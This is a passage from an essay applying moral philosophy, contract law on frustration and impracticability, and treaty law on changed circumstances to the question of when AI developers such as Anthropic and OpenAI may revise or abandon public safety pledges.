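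Sidgwick considers a promisor who comes to believe that performance would harm the promisee. Nobody should hand over what he knows to be poison, even if the promisee insists that it is wholesome food. Sidgwick notes that in such cases the circumstances may be the same and only the promisor's view of them may have changed. This is close to Karnofsky's position on unilateral pauses. Sidgwick finds no clear rule for milder cases in which the two sides simply disagree, and a pause is surely one of these. Habryka, for example, wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a wider pause, though he does not think the RSP is the reason to do it.

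The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, relies less on the promisee's wishes. He thinks someone may break a promise in order to relieve another person's distress if that is "more of a duty" in the circumstances. A slightly better outcome is not enough, and if Ross could do equal good by keeping his promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would keep the promise without hesitation. When another duty does outweigh the promise, the promisor still ought to make it up to the promisee. An amendment clause may narrow what a developer has promised, but on Ross's view, a developer that sets aside something it did promise still has this duty to the promisee.

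Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic without appealing to Ross. He says that essentially nobody wants the company to carry out a senseless pause just because it promised to. He thinks Anthropic may even have been right to change course, but that it still broke promises people had relied on and must accept the consequences. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he would also hold the company to account.

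The loss they have in mind is mostly a loss of trust. Ross's remaining duty is different because the promisor has to fulfill it. Anthropic could lose trust without doing anything for a researcher who had turned down another job because of the pause commitment. It could also make amends to that researcher, perhaps by letting him leave without financial loss, and still find that nobody believed its next pledge.

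### What a right to revise permits

An amendment clause lets a developer replace a faulty test or move a badly drawn threshold without asking anyone's permission. It can also cover larger changes, if the developer makes them openly and for the kind of reason it gave in advance. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. If the company had waited until a test result required a pause and then deleted the requirement, it would have used the clause to avoid the pause it had promised.

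The clause does not withdraw stronger assurances that a company's staff gave elsewhere, and it does not entitle the company to keep inviting trust in a pledge it expects to drop. Scanlon's Principle D also requires people to take due care not to create reasonable but false expectations when others could lose heavily by relying on them. Thomas says that many staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic had not yet decided anything, and its board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But when Anthropic restated the old commitment in May 2025, it could have added that the pause was under review, which someone deciding whether to take a job there would have wanted to know.

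A revision also doesn't undo what people have already done in reliance on the old text. The law may or may not protect them, but they can at least expect the developer to explain the change to them. A developer that wants to avoid such claims can say from the start that it "intends" to pause, the word Habryka and Mowshowitz now want Anthropic to use, though fewer people will then rely on the statement.

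## When does contract law excuse a party because circumstances have changed?

Sidgwick recorded the view that a large enough change in circumstances ends a promise, but he didn't settle how large the change must be. Judges have had to decide this because people who regret a contract often blame changed circumstances. Their rulings do not automatically apply to public pledges, and states have a separate rule for treaties. But judges have considered many of the excuses that AI developers now give, and much of their reasoning would hold even if the party making the promise had received nothing in return.

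### From absolute promises to frustration

English courts at first excused almost nobody. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a landlord sued his tenant for three years' unpaid rent. The tenant answered that Prince Rupert had invaded with an army, driven him off the land and kept him out. The judges of the King's Bench would have excused him from a duty imposed by law, such as a tenant's duty to look after the house, if a storm or an enemy had destroyed the house. But he had promised to pay the rent, and they held him to that promise because "he might have provided against it by his contract". The same point can be made against any developer that wrote its own pledge and made no exception for the event it now complains of.

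Two centuries later, concert promoters hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days at £100 a day. Fire destroyed the hall before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and the promoters sued the defendants, who had let it to them, for what they had spent on advertising and other preparations. The Court of Queen's Bench ruled against the promoters in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). Mr Justice Blackburn accepted the old rule that someone who makes an absolute promise must perform it or pay, even if an accident makes performance impossible, but he did not think every promise was absolute. An author's executors do not have to pay for breach of contract if he dies before finishing a book, and someone who borrows a horse need not return it if it dies through no fault of the borrower. In such contracts both sides assume that a particular person or thing will continue to exist, and Blackburn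 treated that assumption as an unwritten condition. Because the hall had burned down, the promoters did not have to pay for it and the defendants did not have to supply it.

The fire made the music hall contract impossible to perform. In 1902 the illness of Edward VII left people with contracts that they could still perform but that had lost their purpose. C. S. Henry had agreed to pay Paul Krell £75 for the use of a flat in Pall Mall on 26 and 27 June, when the coronation processions were due to pass. The processions did not take place. Henry could still have used the flat, and the written contract did not mention the coronation. But the Court of Appeal held in *Krell v. Henry* (1903) that both men had treated the processions as the foundation of their agreement, so Krell could not recover the £50 that Henry had not yet paid.

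The same court decided *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v. Hutton* the other way. Hutton had hired a boat to take paying passengers to the coronation naval review and on a cruise around the fleet. The King's illness stopped the review too, but the boat could still sail and the passengers could still see the ships. Hutton would probably sell fewer tickets, but the judges thought this was his own commercial risk.

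In the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), Mr Justice Marcus Smith suggests telling the two cases apart by asking whether adjusting the price to the new conditions would have solved the problem. A lower price would have met Hutton's complaint, but no discount would have given Henry his view. A party who would have been satisfied by a lower price has only made a bad bargain, and courts do not release people from bad bargains. A developer that could keep its pledge by spending more is in much the same position as Hutton.

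### Greater cost, foreseeable risks and self-made trouble

In July 1946 Davis Contractors agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for the council at Fareham, for about £92,000. Skilled workers, bricks and timber were scarce after the war, and the winter brought an exceptionally long frost. The job took 22 months and cost the builders £115,233, over a fifth more than the £94,424 they received. They argued that the delay had ended the contract, so the council owed them a reasonable price for the work instead of the agreed one. An arbitrator accepted this and awarded them another £17,258, which excluded costs that were their own fault.

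In *Davis Contractors Ltd. v. Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the builders. Under Lord Radcliffe's test, which English judges still use, a contract is frustrated when, without the fault of either party, circumstances have made performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". Hardship and financial loss are not enough. The builders had built the 78 houses they promised, and Lord Reid thought the job had become more onerous without becoming a different kind of job.

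Radcliffe's test also meant that courts no longer had to pretend the parties had silently agreed on an exception. Reid quoted an earlier judge's example in which a tiger escapes from a travelling menagerie and the milk girl cannot deliver the milk. A court might well excuse the milkman, but it would be odd to read the words "tiger days excepted" into his contract to do so. Radcliffe thought that nobody could say what the actual parties would have agreed if someone had warned them, and that a court should instead compare what they promised with what performance would now involve. This reasoning makes it harder for a developer to defend changing its pledge by saying that the public would have consented.

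The House of Lords also rejected the builders' claim because the shortage should not have surprised them. Their bid included a covering letter that made the offer subject to adequate supplies of labour and materials, but that condition did not become part of the final contract. Lord Somervell said that a builder who promises to finish by a certain day plainly takes the risk of a labour shortage, and should refuse to sign without a protective clause if he is unwilling to take that risk. On this reasoning, an AI developer that describes a danger when it announces a pledge, but makes no exception for it, has accepted the risk.

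The comparison with builders is imperfect. Radcliffe assumed that a contractor would allow for obvious risks in the price it quoted, but a developer that receives nothing for its pledge has no price to raise. It is still free to promise less, or not to promise at all.

Reid also asked when the contract was supposed to have ended, which can be harder to say for a labour shortage than for a fire. He found no moment when the builders could have told the council that the job had changed so much that they needed a new contract. He left open whether gradual change could ever frustrate a contract, but he thought a court should first ask when the contract ended. Developers often point to gradual changes, such as a shift in the political climate, and they should be able to answer the same question.

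A party also cannot rely on an event that it caused or could have controlled. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company operated five trawlers, including the *St Cuthbert*, which it had hired. The government offered it only three licences for the kind of net they used. The company chose three other trawlers, then argued that the lack of a licence had frustrated the hire of the *St Cuthbert*. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Canada, disagreed because the company could have chosen to license that ship.

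In *The Super Servant Two* (1990), a company had agreed to transport a drilling rig on one of its two barges. It planned to use the *Super Servant Two* and had committed the other barge to different customers. The *Super Servant Two* then sank. The Court of Appeal held that this did not frustrate the contract, because the company could still have used the other barge, although it would probably have had to break its other contracts to do so. Keeping both barges busy was sensible, but the company had chosen to leave itself with no spare capacity and could not make the rig's owner bear the consequences.

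Both cases bear on promises about scarce resources. Suppose OpenAI had run short of computing power for safety research because it preferred to use that power for its products. Like the fishing company, it would have had good commercial reasons for its choice, but the shortage would not have excused it from its promise.

### How a surprising event can still be the promisor's risk

*Canary Wharf v. EMA* is the best modern illustration of these limits. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, had a 25-year lease on London offices that ran until 2039. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU ordered the agency to move to Amsterdam. The agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. Otherwise it would have to pay for two headquarters, and the London one had cost about €17.7 million in rent and service charges in 2017.

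Marcus Smith called Britain's departure "a seismic event" and largely accepted the agency's strongest point, that nobody had expected it, but the agency still lost. The parties had committed themselves to the lease in August 2011, when British withdrawal was only a theoretical possibility. The agency's law firm did not consider it in property deals until 2016.

He thought the agency had described the event too narrowly. For the purposes of the lease, the event was the tenant having to leave for reasons beyond its control, and the parties had provided for the tenant leaving, whatever the reason. The agency could transfer the lease or sublet all of the premises, on strict conditions. If it could do neither, it had to keep paying rent. The agency had also asked for a clause that would let it end the lease early, but had signed without one in return for a better deal on the rent.

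Almost any event is unforeseen if described in enough detail. A developer may not have expected a particular election result, but it could have expected governments to change their priorities during the life of its pledge. If the pledge already depended on those priorities, the developer can hardly claim that the result surprised it. A critic can make the opposite mistake by describing the event so broadly ("something went wrong") that no one could ever claim an excuse. The sensible level of detail is the one at which the promisor could have written a useful clause to cover the event.

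The agency also argued that both parties had intended the building to serve as its headquarters for 25 years. The High Court found no such common purpose. The landlord wanted a reliable income, the agency wanted custom-built offices, and they had bargained hard over the terms. The judge also said that any frustration would have been self-induced, because the EU could have made better arrangements for the London lease when it ordered the move. He counted the EU's choices against the agency even though the agency had not made them. A court could respond similarly to a subsidiary that blames its parent company for a broken pledge.

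The judge had to rule before Brexit took place, because the landlord and its lenders wanted certainty. Even so, the agency claimed only that Britain's actual departure would end the lease, not that the referendum or Britain's formal notice of leaving had already done so. Once something has happened, English courts do look ahead and may consider, for example, how long a delay that has already begun is likely to last. But a forecast of an event does not end a contract, so a developer that expects circumstances to change would still have to keep its promise in the meantime.

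### The American rule and the better bearer of risk

The American test is whether performance has become impracticable, which sounds more lenient than "radically different". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) summarises the rule in section 261. A party's duty ends if an event makes performance impracticable through no fault of that party, and the parties made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not occur. The duty remains if the wording of the contract or the circumstances show that the party took the risk. Section 265 applies the same conditions when an event substantially frustrates a party's principal purpose, as happened to Henry.

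The Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has adopted for sales of goods, has a similar rule for sellers in section 2-615. Under the official commentary, a higher cost alone does not excuse a seller unless it results from an unforeseen event that alters the essential nature of the performance. A seller who can still supply part of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers and notify them promptly. By analogy, a developer that could no longer run all the tests it had promised would still have to run the ones it could and tell people which it had dropped.

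A federal appeals court set out the steps of the American analysis in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966). In October 1956 the US government chartered a ship to carry wheat from Texas to Iran. Everyone expected it to go through the Suez Canal, but war broke out and Egypt blocked the canal. The ship went around the Cape of Good Hope, about 3,000 miles further. Its operator wanted the government to pay the extra cost of about $44,000, on top of a contract price of about $306,000. The court asked three questions:

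1. Had something unexpected happened? It had, since the parties had assumed that the ship would take the usual route.
2. Had the contract or custom already placed the risk on one party? The court found no clear answer. The parties knew that the canal might close, because Egypt had nationalised it that summer, but people do not always provide for every danger they recognise. The court therefore did not treat their knowledge as proof that the operator had accepted the risk, though it did apply the next step more strictly.
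3. Had the event made performance commercially impracticable? It had not. The wheat could survive the longer voyage, the ship and crew were fit to make it, and the extra cost was only about 14% of the price.

The court added that a ship's operator was at least as able as its customer to insure against war, and better able to estimate the cost of another route. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield built a general theory on such considerations in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). If a contract does not settle who bears a risk, they argue, courts should place it on the party that could have dealt with it more cheaply. The parties would probably have chosen this themselves, because it leaves more value for them to share.

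Posner and Rosenfield first ask whether one party could have prevented the event at a reasonable cost. If neither could, they ask who was the cheaper insurer. That depends on who could better estimate the event's likelihood and cost, and on who could more easily cover the loss, either by buying insurance or by spreading it over many transactions. The court should excuse the promisor if the promisee was better placed to bear the risk, but a promisor who was better placed must perform or pay damages.

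The theory works well for *Transatlantic*, but its implications for the music hall case are less clear. The defendants were better placed to guard the building against fire, while the promoters had a better idea of how much they were spending on the concerts. A judge would have to decide which advantage mattered more, and the theory does not always provide a way to do that.

The comparison is usually easier for a safety pledge to the public. A developer knows its own plans and finances, and it can set money aside in case it has to stop work, as Anthropic committed to do in 2023. Members of the public can do very little to prevent the events that make a pledge expensive, and they cannot buy useful insurance against a global catastrophe. The developer should therefore normally bear any risk that the pledge does not address. A government is different because it can sometimes control the event.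 If a developer promised a government that it would run a test, and the government then banned the test, the government could hardly complain that the developer had not run it.

### Renegotiating the promise instead of ending it

In English law, frustration automatically ends the contract for both parties, and a court cannot rewrite the terms to make them fairer. This is one reason judges use it sparingly. Some other legal systems require the parties to try to renegotiate first, or allow a judge to adapt the contract.

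The UNIDROIT *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, a model set of rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, begin in article 6.2.1 with the ordinary position that a party must perform even if this has become more onerous. Article 6.2.2 makes an exception for hardship, which means that events have fundamentally altered the balance of the contract, either by raising the cost of what a party must do or by reducing the value of what it receives. The events must meet four conditions:

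- They happened, or the disadvantaged party learned of them, after the parties made the contract.
- That party could not reasonably have taken them into account at the time.
- They were beyond its control.
- It had not assumed the risk of them.

Under article 6.2.3, the disadvantaged party may then ask to renegotiate. It must ask promptly and give its reasons. The request does not by itself entitle it to stop performing. If the parties cannot agree within a reasonable time, either may go to court, which can end the contract or adapt it to restore the balance.

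France adopted a similar rule in 2016, in article 1195 of its Civil Code. If an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not accepted that risk, that party may ask to renegotiate. It must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the parties can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they do not agree on either within a reasonable time, either party may ask the judge to revise or end the contract.

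Section 313 of the German Civil Code lets a party demand that a contract be adapted if the circumstances on which it was based have seriously changed and the parties would not have made the same contract had they foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold that party to the original terms, given how the contract or the law distributes the risk. The party can withdraw only if adaptation is impossible or the other side cannot reasonably be expected to accept it. The section also applies when an important assumption behind the contract turns out to have been wrong from the start, which matters for developers who say they have learned something new. English courts deal with such errors under a separate doctrine of mistake.

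These rules are more generous to the promisor than English law, because they can help someone whose promise has merely become far more expensive to keep. But the promisor has to approach the other side before it acts, and it may end up with a lighter duty rather than none. A developer that could not survive an indefinite pause might still manage a three-month one, in which case a German or French judge would have reason to ask why it had dropped the pause altogether.

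### A checklist for pledges

Suppose a developer promises that a particular outside laboratory will test each of its new models before release, and the laboratory then closes. This example raises the questions that courts have asked about changed circumstances.

1. Did the event happen? The laboratory has closed, and the developer can say when. A rumour that it was about to close would not have been enough.
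2. Was the event foreseen, or could it have been? Small laboratories often lose their funding, so the developer should have considered the possibility. This weakens its case, though *Transatlantic* shows that foreseeing a risk is not always the same as accepting it.
3. Who bore the risk? If the pledge provides for a replacement laboratory, the developer must use one. If it says nothing, the developer was still better able than the public to prepare for the closure, for example by keeping a second laboratory ready.
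4. Who caused the event? If the laboratory closed because the developer, its main customer, had stopped paying it, the developer has no excuse.
5. Is performance radically different, or only dearer? If another laboratory can do the same tests for twice the price, the promise has become dearer. If no one else can do them, the developer is in the position of the defendants in *Taylor v Caldwell*.
6. Did the developer try to renegotiate? English and American courts do not require this, but the French and UNIDROIT rules make it the first step. With a pledge to the public, the developer could publish a proposed replacement and its reasons, and hold back new models while people respond.

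A developer that caused the closure, or had clearly accepted the risk of it, would lose for that reason alone, however great the change. Failing to foresee the closure would count against the developer less, and failing to consult anyone would matter mainly under the rules that require renegotiation.

Even a developer with a good case for being excused may not be free to release untested models. If it promised testing by one laboratory and that laboratory closed, an English court that found the promise frustrated would end it altogether. A German court could ask what purpose the tests served and whether the developer could achieve most of it another way, perhaps by testing the models itself and letting outsiders inspect the results. The German approach suits safety pledges better because the danger that prompted the promise remains after the laboratory closes.

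## When may a state leave a treaty or take back a public declaration?

A state that wants to leave a treaty tends to judge its own case, at least at first, because international courts can generally hear a dispute only if both states have agreed to let them. An AI developer that withdraws a pledge also tends to judge its own case. By contrast, a company that wrongly claims its contract has ended can expect the other party to sue. Lawyers have spent centuries trying to stop states from abusing the treaty rule on changed circumstances, which is called *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing as they are".

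### From Seneca to the Black Sea

The rule began as an idea about private promises. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that he had to keep his word only if nothing had changed since he gave it. If he had promised to appear in court for a friend and his own son then fell ill, he could stay at home. In the 13th century, Thomas Aquinas cited Seneca when he argued that someone who made an honest promise may be excused from keeping it if the circumstances of the people or the business have changed.

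Taken literally, Seneca's rule would release almost everyone from their promises, since something always changes. Grotius narrowed it to promises whose sole reason was plainly the existing state of affairs. He denied that other promises contain an unspoken condition that things will stay as they are.

Russia showed how a powerful state could use a looser rule to escape a treaty. After its defeat in the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris (1856) barred it from keeping a navy in the Black Sea. In October 1870, while France, one of the victors, was losing a war against Prussia, Russia announced that these clauses no longer bound it. It pointed to changes since 1856, including the union of two neighbouring principalities into what became Romania. The European powers, including Russia, met in London and in January 1871 signed a declaration accepting that no state could free itself from a treaty without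 the consent of the other parties. Two months later, they agreed to lift the restrictions.

### The conditions in Article 62

The London Declaration left a state no way out except consent. The modern rule, in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), offers a narrow one. It takes the form of a prohibition: a state may not rely on a change of circumstances unless it meets every condition. In the text that Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), published, there are five:

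1. Circumstances have changed since the states concluded the treaty. A fact that was there all along, and that one party noticed late, is not a change. Karnofsky's view that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea would fail at this point.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. The old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. One party's private hopes are not enough.
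5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. This is close to the English test for frustration, but it looks only at what remains to be done.

A state that meets all five conditions still cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation it owed to another party to the treaty. If several developers agreed to hold back a certain kind of model, and one of them broke the agreement and set off a race, that developer could not cite the race as its reason for leaving under this rule.

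A state that could end a treaty under Article 62 may choose to suspend it instead. During the suspension, it must not do anything that tends to obstruct resuming the treaty. By the same principle, a developer that suspended a promise to test its models would have to keep the people and tools it needed to start testing again.

### Notice, delay and conciliation

Articles 65 to 68 set out how a state must proceed:

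1. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead by sending the other parties a formal instrument. It can change its mind at any time before its notice takes effect.
3. If another party objects, they look for a settlement by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.
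4. If they have not found one within 12 months of the objection, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side appoints one of its own nationals and one foreigner, and these four choose a chairman. The commission then has 12 months to report.

The conciliators can only recommend a settlement. Under these articles, one side can take a dispute to court on its own only if it concerns peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override. A contested departure could therefore take more than two years and end in a report that the departing state is free to ignore.

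The procedure still requires a state to give its reasons and hear objections before it acts. Anthropic explained itself at length in February 2026, but its board had already approved the new policy, so the public could object only afterwards.

### Iceland and the fishing limits

In 1961 Britain recognised an exclusive Icelandic fishing zone of 12 miles and agreed to withdraw its boats from it over three years. In return, Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either country take a dispute about an extension to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. Ten years later Iceland claimed the fishing rights over its whole continental shelf. When Britain took the dispute to the ICJ, Iceland refused to take part but wrote that modern fleets were exploiting the surrounding seas more and more heavily and that its vital interests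 were at stake.

The International Court of Justice (1973) accepted that a fundamental change in circumstances can sometimes end a treaty, and said that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention largely restated customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the convention. It then ruled by 14 votes to one that it could hear the case. To end an obligation, a change must make performance "essentially different from that originally undertaken". The judges did not decide whether fishing had changed as much as Iceland claimed, because the only obligation before them was the duty to come to court, which had not changed since 1961.

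Iceland also seemed to argue that it had made a commitment in exchange for something that was now worthless, since by 1971 many countries, including Britain, claimed 12-mile limits of their own. The judges replied that recognition of its limit may have been Iceland's motive for signing, but the agreement was also meant to settle later claims. They held that Iceland had already received its benefits under the agreement and now had to meet its own obligations.

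Safety frameworks also contain several promises, and a change that undermines one may leave the others as easy to keep as before. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it also dropped its promise to tell the US government about models that needed stronger protection. A race between developers may mean that a developer loses more by pausing, but it hardly makes notifying an official more difficult.

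Britain had made the more ambitious argument that changed circumstances never allow a state to end a treaty by itself. It said the state may only call for termination and, if another party disagrees, submit the dispute to someone with the power to decide it. The Court did not have to rule on this argument, because the 1961 agreement already sent such disputes to it.

### The dams on the Danube

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with major works at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian side. In 1989 Hungary stopped its share of the work, saying the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty, which had no withdrawal clause.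 That October Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into its canal.

Hungary pleaded several changes of circumstances, and AI developers have since given strikingly similar reasons. The International Court of Justice (1997) rejected them all.

The first was political. Both countries had communist governments in 1977, and Hungary described the treaty as a vehicle for "socialist integration", which had since disappeared. Both had also moved to market economies. The judges agreed that politics had mattered when the two states signed. But the treaty was for producing electricity, controlling floods and improving navigation, which a country can want under any government. The judges therefore found that neither the political conditions nor the economic system was an essential basis of the parties' consent.

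Hungary also argued that the project had become less profitable. The Court thought this might be true, but saw no evidence that profits had fallen far enough to transform Hungary's obligations.

Hungary's most appealing argument was that people knew far more about the environment than in 1977 and that environmental law had developed. The Court did not think these developments were "completely unforeseen". Three articles of the treaty required the parties to protect water quality, nature and fishing, and left them to agree on the means as they went along, so the project could be adapted to new knowledge. The Court also found that the changes Hungary cited, even taken together, did not radically transform its obligations.

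The Court treated the parties' power to revise the treaty as a reason to stay in it, since they could adapt it without ending it. The same reasoning would apply to the Update Process in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A company that writes such a clause expects to learn things, and when it learns that a test is ambiguous, it can rewrite the test. The comparison is imperfect because Hungary and Czechoslovakia had to agree on each adjustment, while Anthropic's board could amend the policy alone. Anthropic therefore had more freedom to adapt its pledge, which makes it harder to argue that new information forced the company to drop it.

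Hungary's separate plea of necessity resembles the claim that a weightier duty overrides a promise. A state that breaks an obligation can avoid responsibility if breaking it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The state must also not have helped cause the situation or seriously harmed an essential interest of the other state. The Court added that the state is not the sole judge of whether it meets these conditions.

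The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but was not persuaded that it was in peril. In June 1989, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were complete. This uncertainty was serious, but the Court required proof of a real peril. A distant danger could count as "imminent" if it was certain to arrive eventually.

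Hungary could also have protected itself by putting gravel back into the river below Nagymaros or by purifying river water for Budapest, and the extra expense did not excuse it from doing so. Its own record also counted against it. It had asked to slow the work in 1983, mostly for economic reasons, then to speed it up in 1989, and three months later it suspended the work.

Anthropic's fear that a lone pause might leave the world less safe would face the same difficulty, because it too was a forecast. The Court's standard arguably suits rivers better than a fast-moving technology, where proof may come too late to help. But if uncertainty calls for caution, it usually favours keeping a promise to pause. Hungary invoked an uncertain danger to stop building, whereas a developer that abandons a pause commitment invokes one to carry on.

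Even a successful plea of necessity would not have ended the treaty. It would have excused Hungary from its obligation only while the necessity lasted, and Hungary itself accepted that it would have owed compensation.

Hungary also left the treaty improperly, giving only six days' notice. It complained about Variant C before Czechoslovakia had diverted any water, and its own abandonment of the works had prompted that scheme. According to the press release on the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the treaty remained in force and both sides had broken their obligations. They had to compensate each other and negotiate a way to achieve the treaty's aims in light of events since 1989.

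### A plea that succeeded

The European Economic Community made a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1980 that included trade concessions. The Community's Council suspended the concessions in 1991, when Yugoslavia was breaking up and at war. Racke, a German company that imported wine from Serbia, challenged the decision. Kokott and Hoffmeister, in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, report that the Court of Justice of the European Communities upheld the suspension in 1998, finding that the Council had not violated the customary rules on a fundamental change of circumstances.

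The European judges treated peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out the cooperation as essential conditions of the agreement. The Community could hardly go on cooperating with a state that was falling apart, whereas a dam can produce electricity under any government. The Council had also suspended the concessions rather than ended them for good, and a suspension is easier to justify.

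The judges were lenient too. They asked only whether the Council had made an obvious error in assessing the situation, and they held that the detailed steps in Article 65 were not part of customary law. In the Danube case a year earlier, Hungary and Slovakia had both accepted that the procedural articles at least generally reflected customary law. The European judges may have been lenient partly because they were reviewing a decision of their own Community. A developer's board that reviews its own company's reasons for dropping a pledge is even closer to the decision.

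### When a public declaration binds a state

A treaty has at least two parties, while most AI pledges come from one company that receives no promise in return. The nearest legal parallel to such a pledge is a public declaration by a single state.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year the French president and his ministers announced that France would stop such tests once that year's series was over. *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) established that a public declaration like this binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if other states give nothing in exchange and don't reply. The court thus required less than contract judges, who usually look for an exchange, and less than Grotius, who let a speaker take back a promise that nobody had accepted.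 It held that France was bound and had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. Since this gave Australia what it wanted, the court found that there was nothing left to decide.

France had never said that it was undertaking a legal obligation. As *Word Made Law*, an article on the decision, points out, the ruling spared the judges from deciding whether the tests were illegal, and France might well have ignored a ruling that they were. A court in that position has a strong reason to interpret a politician's words as a promise.

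The ICJ was more cautious in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would accept an African commission's decision even if it ran the border through Mali's capital. The judges did not treat this as a legal undertaking, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted to be bound. France could not easily have made such an agreement with the whole world.

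The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, drew ten guiding principles from such cases. A state may address a declaration to the entire international community. The declaration binds the state only if it is public, shows that the state intends to be bound, uses clear and specific terms, and comes from someone with the authority to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority automatically, and others may have it within their own field. If the extent of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.

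Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment would do fairly well by these standards. The company published it officially, called it a commitment and described when training would stop. The stronger assurances that employees gave in conversation would count only if the company had authorised them to speak for it. A Seoul signatory's promise would do much worse, because the signatory had yet to choose the thresholds it promised to respect. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power falls in between, because the figure was specific but the company reportedly never settled how to calculate it.

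The audience's reactions also matter. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council gave assurances about their nuclear weapons to states that had none, and those states doubted that the assurances were binding. The Commission thought the wording proved them right. Similarly, if informed readers treated a safety pledge as empty when it first appeared, their reaction is some evidence that it was.

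### Taking a declaration back

Under Principle 10, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission lists three things to consider:

- what the declaration itself provides about revocation
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Article 62 requires a state to meet every condition for leaving a treaty, but the factors for taking back a declaration are matters of degree to weigh together, and the principle gives no formula for weighing them. A state might need only a modest change in circumstances if its declaration has a clear revocation clause and no one has relied on it, but would presumably need a dramatic change if the declaration has no provision for revoking it and others have relied on it.

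Anthropic's best argument under Principle 10 would be that it disclosed from the start, in its Update Process, that the policy could change. The evidence that people relied on the pledge is mixed. People say they chose jobs because of it, but few have given details. The political shift and the ambiguous tests would be weaker grounds, for the same reasons that Hungary's argument failed. Regulation would have made the policy easier to keep, but the pause was meant to prevent catastrophes, and that purpose doesn't depend on who is in government.

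OpenAI could not use Principle 10 to defend the reported shortfall in computing power, because it never announced that it was revoking anything. When a promisor stops performing without saying so, nobody has a chance to ask whether its reasons are arbitrary.

### Where the parallel fails

AI developers are not states. Article 1 of the International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* limits it to treaties between states, the guiding principles cover only declarations by states, and only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ. Neither a researcher nor a government that believes Anthropic revoked its pledge arbitrarily can take the company to a treaty court.

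The rule that a declaration alone can bind a state may also not suit companies. States have no legislature above them, so they depend heavily on one another's word. Companies operate under national laws, which mostly do not enforce promises given without anything in return. The *Nuclear Tests* ruling shows that a legal system can treat a unilateral public statement as an obligation, but not that every legal system should.

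The treaty procedure also relies on foreign ministries to read notices and know how to object, which is why Article 65 lets a state go ahead if three months pass without an objection. Most of the people a safety pledge protects would never hear that the developer planned to withdraw it, so their silence would not mean that they agreed.

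## Does the theory of efficient breach justify breaking a safety pledge?

A developer with no excuse for breaking its pledge may still believe that everyone would be better off if it did. Economists and lawyers have defended breaching some contracts on that ground. Under the theory of efficient breach, a promise still binds, but the promisor may do well to break it if its gain exceeds the promisee's loss, because it can then pay for the whole loss and still be better off. Anthropic did not use this theory when it dropped its pause commitment. But its Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and a developer used to weighing benefits against risks could easily treat a promise the same way.

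### From Holmes's bad man to the economists

The theory goes back to *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man would. A bad man cares about what a court will do to him, not whether he is doing wrong. If he breaks a contract, the court will usually make him pay, so Holmes concluded that the legal duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. He cited the English judge Edward Coke, who had objected to forcing a man to grant a lease he had promised because Coke thought the man had meant to keep a choice between granting it and paying damages.

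Holmes asked his listeners to set morality aside only while they studied what courts do. He was not recommending the bad man's conduct, and he called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life".

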